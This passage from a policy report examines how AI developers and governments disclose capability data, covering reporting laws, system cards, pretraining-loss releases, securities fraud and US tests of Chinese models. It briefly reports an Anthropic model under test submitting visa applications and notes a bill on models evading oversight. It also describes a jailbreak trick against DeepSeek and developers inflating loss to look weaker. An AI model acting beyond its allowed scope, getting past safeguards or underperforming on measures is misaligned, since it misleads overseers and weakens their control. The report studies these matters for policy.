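Under that chapter, signatories send the AI Office a report on each covered model, including a description of its capabilities, before releasing the model in the EU. In their safety frameworks, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. Competitors would be very interested in that forecast. Signatories publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

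The duty to report incidents has been less clear in practice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be partly responsible. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a computer and reads files may not have caused any of these results, even though it has shown an alarming ability.

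### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The fine in the table applies to a company that ignores an order to correct a violation, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Competitors don't receive the results, so the law gives them little information.

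China's main rules for chatbots, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply based on how a company uses a model, not how much computing power the model needed. A company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators publish the names of registered services. The assessments mostly cover content, such as banned political speech and discrimination, but inspectors can also demand explanations of the training data and algorithms.

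The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. American companies therefore would not learn from the registration list whether Chinese developers were keeping much better models private, a question Alex Stamos raised. Chinese officials may know the answer through other channels.

### What Washington has required

The United States briefly required AI developers to report capability data to the federal government. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, their security and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September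 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports but never finished it, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

His administration returned to the subject in June 2026 with an executive order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release, and the order provides for a classified benchmark from the National Security Agency (NSA). Participation is voluntary. A shared benchmark could let one body compare several developers' models on the same test, which the state laws don't do. Officials would then have better evidence about the American companies, and perhaps about any Chinese model they could download. The companies would learn nothing about each other as long as the scores stayed classified.

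On September 29, 2026, the heads of several AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, and a second executive order came out the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. President Trump has called the commitment "morally binding", which suggests that a company could break it without breaking the law.

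Two weeks later the administration sounded much less relaxed. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, then told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

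Accounts of this demand disagree about its legal force. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) calls it a binding mechanism that ended voluntary oversight, but also says the penalties are unclear. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15, after issuing the warning, and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force assigned Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, to build a reporting system that did not yet exist. It has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach.

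The evidence suggests that the October demand was political pressure. A White House task force cannot create a duty for private companies without a statute, or an order or regulation based on one, as the 2023 reporting order was. No account of the demand identifies such a basis. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behavior or alarming new capabilities before they caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule would cover a rogue model only if it caused such an incident.

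Companies could still have good reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers. Developers also want the government's goodwill and contracts. The pressure may since have eased. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post from the software company Emergent and a weak source, says that in November the task force advised agencies to limit companies' liability for a year to encourage voluntary reports. If so, the administration was not treating the reports as compulsory either.

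Congress could decide what developers must report. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, before any harm occurred. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers were taking precautions. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. In the same week, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would turn recent and pending state laws into a national standard. That standard would make existing duties more uniform but would still not require developers to publish how their models compare.

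Officials in the three states can already accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits. An unwritten demand from a task force would be unlikely to qualify in any of the three.

### Which rules would tell a rival who is ahead?

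Suppose Halden is a large California developer and the model that found 300 flaws in hospital software is still internal. If Halden has assessed the model's catastrophic risk, it must send the state a confidential summary. It does not have to file an incident report, because finding the flaws hurt nobody. If Halden releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. Halden would probably say there that the model is very good at finding software flaws, but it would not have to mention the thirty engineers or the cost of the search. The competitor that overestimated Halden's lead would then have official confirmation of the model's ability, but might not learn how much labor and money the search took.

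Competitors might learn a little more from New York's register. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model with a planned total of more than 10^26 operations. If a wealthy newcomer appeared on the register, competitors could infer that it had begun a training run of that size, perhaps months before a release. They would learn nothing new about OpenAI or Google, which are already known to be training such models. The EU's public list allows a similar inference and should include more companies, because its threshold is lower.

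A threshold based on computing power also misses a rival that gets good results with less computing. Judging by its size and the amount of text it learned from, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is one-thirtieth of the American threshold and one-third of the European one. V3 was behind the best-known recent misjudgment of an AI developer's costs, but it would have fallen below the threshold in every law in the table, even if DeepSeek had been based in San Francisco. The EU Act's basic duties, such as publishing a summary of training content, apply to smaller general-purpose models too, but that summary would not have corrected anyone's view of the cost.

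Confidential reports could correct a competitor's false belief only if the officials who received them told the competitor something. The state laws provide for yearly public summaries, with California's first due on January 1, 2027, but these must be anonymous and cover incidents rather than progress. If an official learned from a confidential filing that Halden's model was less impressive than competitors feared, the official would have no established way to reassure them.

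In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a more revealing disclosure, in which developers would report how large a part AI plays in building their new models. This would help competitors judge whether a small lead was likely to grow. If AI was speeding up everyone's research about equally, they would have less reason to panic about a three-month gap.

The figures would be easy to misread. Halden might truthfully report that AI wrote nearly all its code, while people still chose every experiment and spent most of their time waiting for results. Another company might count only research projects that AI ran from start to finish, and report a much lower share even though AI helped it more. Developers would need a common definition, and preferably an estimate of how much faster their work had become. Even then, publishing the figures would show competitors when a developer's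 lead was real as well as when it was not. In Ding's model, a rival speeds up when it sees strong evidence that a developer is advanced, and little evidence would be stronger than an official report that the developer's AI had begun to build its successor.

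## How complete and truthful are companies' own claims?

Because the laws make so little capability data public, rivals mostly rely on what developers choose to publish. American law can punish a company for publishing something false, but it seldom requires the company to disclose what it left out.

### System cards and transparency scores

A developer's fullest account of a model is usually its system card, which can run to hundreds of pages. It normally gives scores on benchmarks the developer chose, the results of tests for dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research, and the developer's reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release. Many cards also summarize what outside testers found. They usually describe the training data only in broad terms and omit the model's size, the computing power used to train it and the cost, so a competitor can't tell from the card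 what it would cost to match the model. OpenAI withheld such details from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

Developers have also published model cards late or not at all. In the spring of 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card because the company did not consider it a frontier model. California now requires a report with each covered model, but developers still choose most of the tests.

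The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure how much companies disclose, using 100 indicators that cover what went into a model, the model itself and its use after release. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all scored in the middle, and the researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

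The average had been 58 in 2024. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and scored a different group of companies. But some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

For a competitor, the total score matters less than which indicators a company missed. Halden could score well by describing its data workers and usage policies while keeping its training compute secret. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. They published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score highly from memory, so a rival that doesn't know about the overlap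 could overestimate the model.

Companies also disclose less than they have promised. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored those fifteen and Apple, which joined later, on public evidence that they had kept all eight. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero because they had shown no public evidence of keeping that commitment, though some may have had good security that they never described.

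### OpenAI's pretraining loss and Anthropic's reply

In late 2026 developers began to publish data of a kind that system cards leave out. On November 22, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token (a word or part of one) in a text, the tester records the probability, *p*, that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

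loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A lower loss means that a model typically gives the correct token a higher probability. That probability is about 40 percent for GPT-4o (loss of 0.904), about 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761), and about 48 percent for an unreleased model from November (0.732).

OpenAI chose both the measure and the test text, which came from its own private code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted that the release gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss and to cross each limit only once they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

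*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculates from these data that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times faster. A competitor could use those rates to convert the 0.029 gap in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model into about ten weeks of progress at the new rate, or almost sixteen months at the old one.

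Which rate to use depends on why the loss fell. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test text was small and that OpenAI's models have not all split text into tokens the same way, which can change the loss. Mowshowitz still treats the figures as good evidence that progress is accelerating.

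Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reproduces many of the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks.

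| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | OpenAI | 0.732 | Not published |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
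| Internal model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A competitor that looked only at loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, even though o3 was more capable.

The table could also mislead readers who compare the two companies. Anthropic's losses are less than a third of OpenAI's, but the two sets can't be compared because they were measured on different texts and with different tokens. The capability scores are more comparable, but Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. That difference alone might explain Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra.

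Including internal models also makes Anthropic's recent progress look faster. Its loss fell by about 0.02 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then about twice as fast until the internal model in November. Almost half of that later drop is the gap between the internal model and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, so a rival following only released models could miss it. Seven months and a handful of models are too little to establish a trend.

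Anthropic replied within two weeks, and some commentators then asked Google to follow. The reply looks a little like the unraveling that Grossman and Milgrom described, in which one disclosure makes everyone else's silence look worse. But Kaplan had other reasons to publish, because Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI's proposal and needed data to make its case, and the data showed Anthropic in a strong position.

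The same week, another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, corrected a common overestimate of the computing power used to train Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some of the most capable, had each taken less than 10^26 operations, and often far less. The American state laws usually set their threshold at 10^26, so they could miss some leading Claude models, just as they would have missed DeepSeek's V3. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25, which this disclosure supports. The disclosure would have been more useful to rivals if it had given a figure for each model.

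### How much of the research does AI do?

Neither loss nor benchmark scores show how fast a developer will improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic published some of this evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

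IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the tasks with complete autonomy, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of them.

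A competitor can't easily work out from the 26 percent figure how much faster research is going. If every task used to take the same time, Claude now finishes its 26 percent instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real figure could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or lower because people have to check its work. The jump from less than 1 percent is also hard to interpret, because a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time.

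Anthropic chose the measure and used its own models to do the grading. The company calls the system a prototype and says that comparing developers would require a common method and independent checks. It plans to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

The same release reported that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI development in one week of July went to safety research. Anthropic considers this a low estimate because it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability. A single week proves little, but regular figures would show whether the company was shifting its effort towards safety or away from it, which could matter to a rival deciding whether to slow down.

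Google DeepMind gave a calmer account of its own progress. It said in October that its internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

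Competitors would probably find that reassuring, but they would have to trust an index that DeepMind devised and calculated itself. Its figures also don't show whether DeepMind or Anthropic has automated more, because DeepMind counted code changes and Anthropic counted research tasks. If 88 percent of DeepMind's code changes needed a person, about 12 percent did not, which is less than the 26 percent of Anthropic's measured work that Claude led. But Claude did none of that work without people, so DeepMind is ahead if only work done without people is compared.

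The reassurance didn't last long either. In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His statement and the earlier reassurance could both be true, since DeepMind released several models between them. Rivals cannot tell whether the work sped up that autumn or DeepMind only described it differently.

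### False claims to investors

If a developer lies about such figures, its investors are the people most likely to have a legal remedy. The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact, and half-truths that mislead by omission, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers startups that sell shares privately as well as listed companies. But the accuser has to show that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. Judges also usually dismiss vague boasts such as "world-class AI" as puffery that no investor would rely on.

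Specific numerical claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help. According to the indictment, he claimed that the app automated more than 90 percent of transactions, when the real rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

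Presto Automation, a listed company, had made a similar claim about software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in January 2025 that Presto had told the public its product removed the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders needed human help. Both cases concerned hidden labor, much like that of the thirty engineers in Halden's announcement. If Halden told investors that its model had found the 300 flaws alone, it could be committing the same kind of fraud.

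The law is stricter when a company offers shares to the public. The company must file a registration statement, and under Section 11 of the Securities Act investors can sue over a material falsehood in that document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. In 1983 the Supreme Court described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't. Congress also excluded initial public offerings from a law that shields many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits.

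In 2026, Anthropic said publicly that Claude wrote 80 percent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a securities filing that October, it said that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90 percent in September and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). An error in the earlier claim would be securities fraud only if Anthropic had been dishonest or reckless and the statement was connected with a sale of securities. A company can be liable even for an honest mistake in a registration statement that has taken effect.

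This gives competitors good reason to trust the later figure more, but doesn't make the figure more useful to them. An engineer who contributes 45 times as much code may not be doing research 45 times as fast.

Rivals may learn more from the rest of a registration statement. A company going public has to publish audited accounts, which include its total spending on research and development. It also has to discuss its main risks and large financial commitments, such as contracts for computing power. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run would have been harder to misread next to accounts like these. But accounts don't usually divide the spending by model, so Halden's would not show how much it spent searching for software flaws.

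### Claims to customers and about catastrophic risk

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that deceive consumers, even if it can't prove intent. Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98 percent accuracy when independent testing had found 53 percent on general content, little better than guessing. The tool's model had been trained mainly for academic writing. Workado paid no fine, but it agreed to stop making such claims without reliable evidence, to keep that evidence and to notify customers.

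A misled competitor has less protection. Federal law lets companies sue a rival over false advertising, but they have to show harm to their sales or reputation. If Halden falsely boasted about an unreleased model and a competitor wasted $200 million trying to catch up, the competitor would struggle to show that kind of harm. It would have to hope that investors, customers or a regulator challenged the same statement. American securities law would also rarely apply to a Chinese developer that sold no securities in the United States, even if its claims caused alarm there.

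California's SB 53 covers some statements that securities and consumer law might miss, and it doesn't require anyone to show that an investor or customer lost money. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

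This clause could apply to a developer that understated its model's abilities. If Halden's tests showed that its model could carry out a major cyberattack without supervision and Halden publicly denied it, the denial would conceal a catastrophic risk. A false claim to lead the world in mathematics would probably fall outside the clause, even though it might worry competitors just as much.

### Silence and understatement

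A company faces much less legal risk for saying nothing than for saying something misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored large amounts of a high-sulfur fuel oil, because it had not warned them that a new international rule would soon restrict the use of such fuel in shipping. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a half-truth can violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but a pure omission can't, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. The Court gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. If he doesn't tell his parents, that is a pure omission, but if he tells them only that he had dessert, that is a half-truth.

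The Court contrasted this with Section 11, which lets investors sue when a registration statement omits required facts. Going public therefore limits a developer's freedom to stay silent, but only about facts that the disclosure rules cover. Those rules might cover a powerful internal model if it were important enough to the business. A developer could still reasonably conclude that investors needed to know about its revenue and risks, but not about a score from an experiment that might never become a product.

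Understatement is usually lawful too, if the company's words are true and don't mislead. A developer may describe its progress as steady, publish a modest score or wait until a model is ready for sale before mentioning it. But a false denial can be fraud. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company publicly denied that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who had sold too cheaply were able to sue. A developer that told investors it had no model better than its public one, while using such a model every day, would risk a similar lawsuit.

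A specific claim with legal consequences is therefore better evidence to a rival of a developer's minimum capability than of its maximum. Suppose a developer's true capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and it truthfully reports that its released model scores 60. The rival can rule out everything below 60. With no other information, its best guess is 80, but the truth could be as high as 100. The law has protected the rival from an empty boast, but the rival still doesn't know how much the developer has kept back. If it is cautious, it might plan for 100 and speed up anyway.

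Punishing false claims can also make true ones more alarming. Rivals have more reason to believe a company's number if publishing a false one could lead to a fraud case, so a developer with a real lead can prove it just by publishing. That would calm a rival that had feared something worse, but it could provoke one that had assumed the claims were hype.

Developers would have a stronger reason to make their models look weak if they agreed to slow down at some level of capability, as Pachocki proposes. According to 机器之心, Kaplan objects to using loss as a measure partly because developers can easily make it look worse. A developer could change how it finishes pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, and get a higher loss without weakening the final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost no revenue. To lower a broad capability score,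 it would have to make its product worse or misreport the result, which auditors would have a better chance of catching. The higher loss would still be a true figure, but a competitor that took it as a sign of slow progress could be badly surprised when the model came out.

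## What do governments say about their own AI and about their rivals'?

The laws that let investors and consumers challenge a company's false claims do not apply to a government that boasts about its own AI or exaggerates a rival's. Governments are accountable to auditors and legislators, and are subject to a few weak disclosure rules. Those rules cover ordinary office software much better than the military and intelligence systems that other countries worry about.

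### A government describing itself

Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly list of how they use AI. President Trump first ordered these inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later. The combined inventory for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. Each entry describes what the AI is for and, if it could affect people's rights or safety, how the agency manages the risk. The entries include little about performance. If the Department of Veterans Affairs used Halden's model to search its hospitals' software, its inventory might describe the search's purpose but not how many flaws the model found.

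The White House budget office sets the rules for the inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checks the inventories and can recommend changes but can't order them. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

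The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish their individual uses of AI, and other agencies may leave out classified ones. In 2022 the GAO reported that the Defense Department's unclassified list had at least 685 AI projects, but outsiders could not tell how many more were classified. A 2024 framework from President Biden's White House told national security agencies to list their highest-impact uses every year, but the list went to the national security adviser, not the public. In June 2026 President Trump replaced the memorandum behind that framework. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the new memorandum includes "assurance" and "accountability" among its aims and orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

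Congress can require agencies to tell it more than they tell the public, because they can put sensitive facts in a classified report or annex. This helps Congress supervise the armed forces but doesn't affect what foreign governments believe. Some public reports to Congress are about rivals rather than American forces. In its annual report *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), the Department of Defense warns that China's buildup has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable", but it doesn't publish a matching assessment of how American forces look to the Chinese government.

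People affected by a claim that an agency has published can ask for a correction under the Information Quality Act of 2000 if they think the claim is false. The act and its guidelines require agencies to consider these requests and to ensure that the information they release is accurate and objective. Agencies usually aim to reply within 60 days, and a dissatisfied requester can appeal, but only to the same agency. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a trade group challenged the government's statements about salt and blood pressure. A federal appeals court held that the act gives nobody a legal right to correct information, so the agency makes the final decision. The act doesn't cover secret estimates, because it applies only to information that an agency has released to the public, and it doesn't bind Congress.

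Other governments' disclosure rules have similar gaps. British departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. This requirement is government policy, not statute, and departments can withhold details for national security. By January 2025, almost a year after the policy became compulsory, they had published only 33 records. The EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register the high-risk systems they use, with police and migration systems in a non-public section. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months. The act does not apply to military, defense or national security uses. China has no comparable national inventory. Its open-government rules let people request official records but forbid the release of state secrets.

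### American tests of Chinese models

The most detailed official statements about a rival's AI come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told it to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. That September it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

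Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, summed up the results more bluntly in the NIST press release that announced them, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. He said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". A company that disagreed with the test results could ask for a correction, but the government's information quality guidelines exempt press releases, so the statement most likely to reach other countries had less protection against error than the results themselves.

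CAISI's later reports were more measured. In December 2025, it called Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but it slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It published these scores, among others:

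| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking problems | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
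| PUMaC 2024 | Contest mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

To combine such scores, CAISI treats models as students taking an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

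According to DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out only two months earlier. Someone in Washington or Beijing who relied on that report would therefore think the gap was six months smaller than someone who relied on CAISI's would.

Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks but 33 to 39 points behind on the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench), for which DeepSeek had not reported results. CAISI weights five subjects equally, then divides each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. Those three benchmarks carry half the total weight because CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cybersecurity test and ARC-AGI-2 the only test of abstract reasoning. An evaluator who gave most of the weight to mathematics and science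 would report a much smaller gap.

CAISI committed to its full set of tests before it saw the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Two of the three tests with large gaps use questions that are not public, so a developer would have had trouble training on them. The eight-month figure is therefore more believable than DeepSeek's, but it is an average over abilities that differ widely. It also compares only released models, so it doesn't show what developers in either country have kept back.

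### Who publishes, and why

Foreign readers have reason to doubt CAISI because of its position in the US government. Its parent department promotes American industry, and NIST, the agency in that department that houses CAISI, describes the center as part of an effort to "advance American leadership in AI". The White House has also interfered with CAISI's staff and publications. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order that set up a classified benchmark.

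Members of both parties criticized the order to stop publishing. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces a letter in which the Republican senator praised the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda. One such result, in the December report, was that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when the model was asked in Chinese and about 7 percent in English.

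Despite its mandate, CAISI has published some favorable findings about Chinese models. Its 2025 report found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but its 2026 report found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that a propaganda office would probably have left out. CAISI's unpublished evaluations are a greater problem. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald, but has released only a handful. If officials publish reports only when Chinese models look weak, the published reports can be misleading as a whole even if each one is accurate.

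Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model. They tested whether it could turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

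The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is unusually open about its limits. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so their scores do not show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

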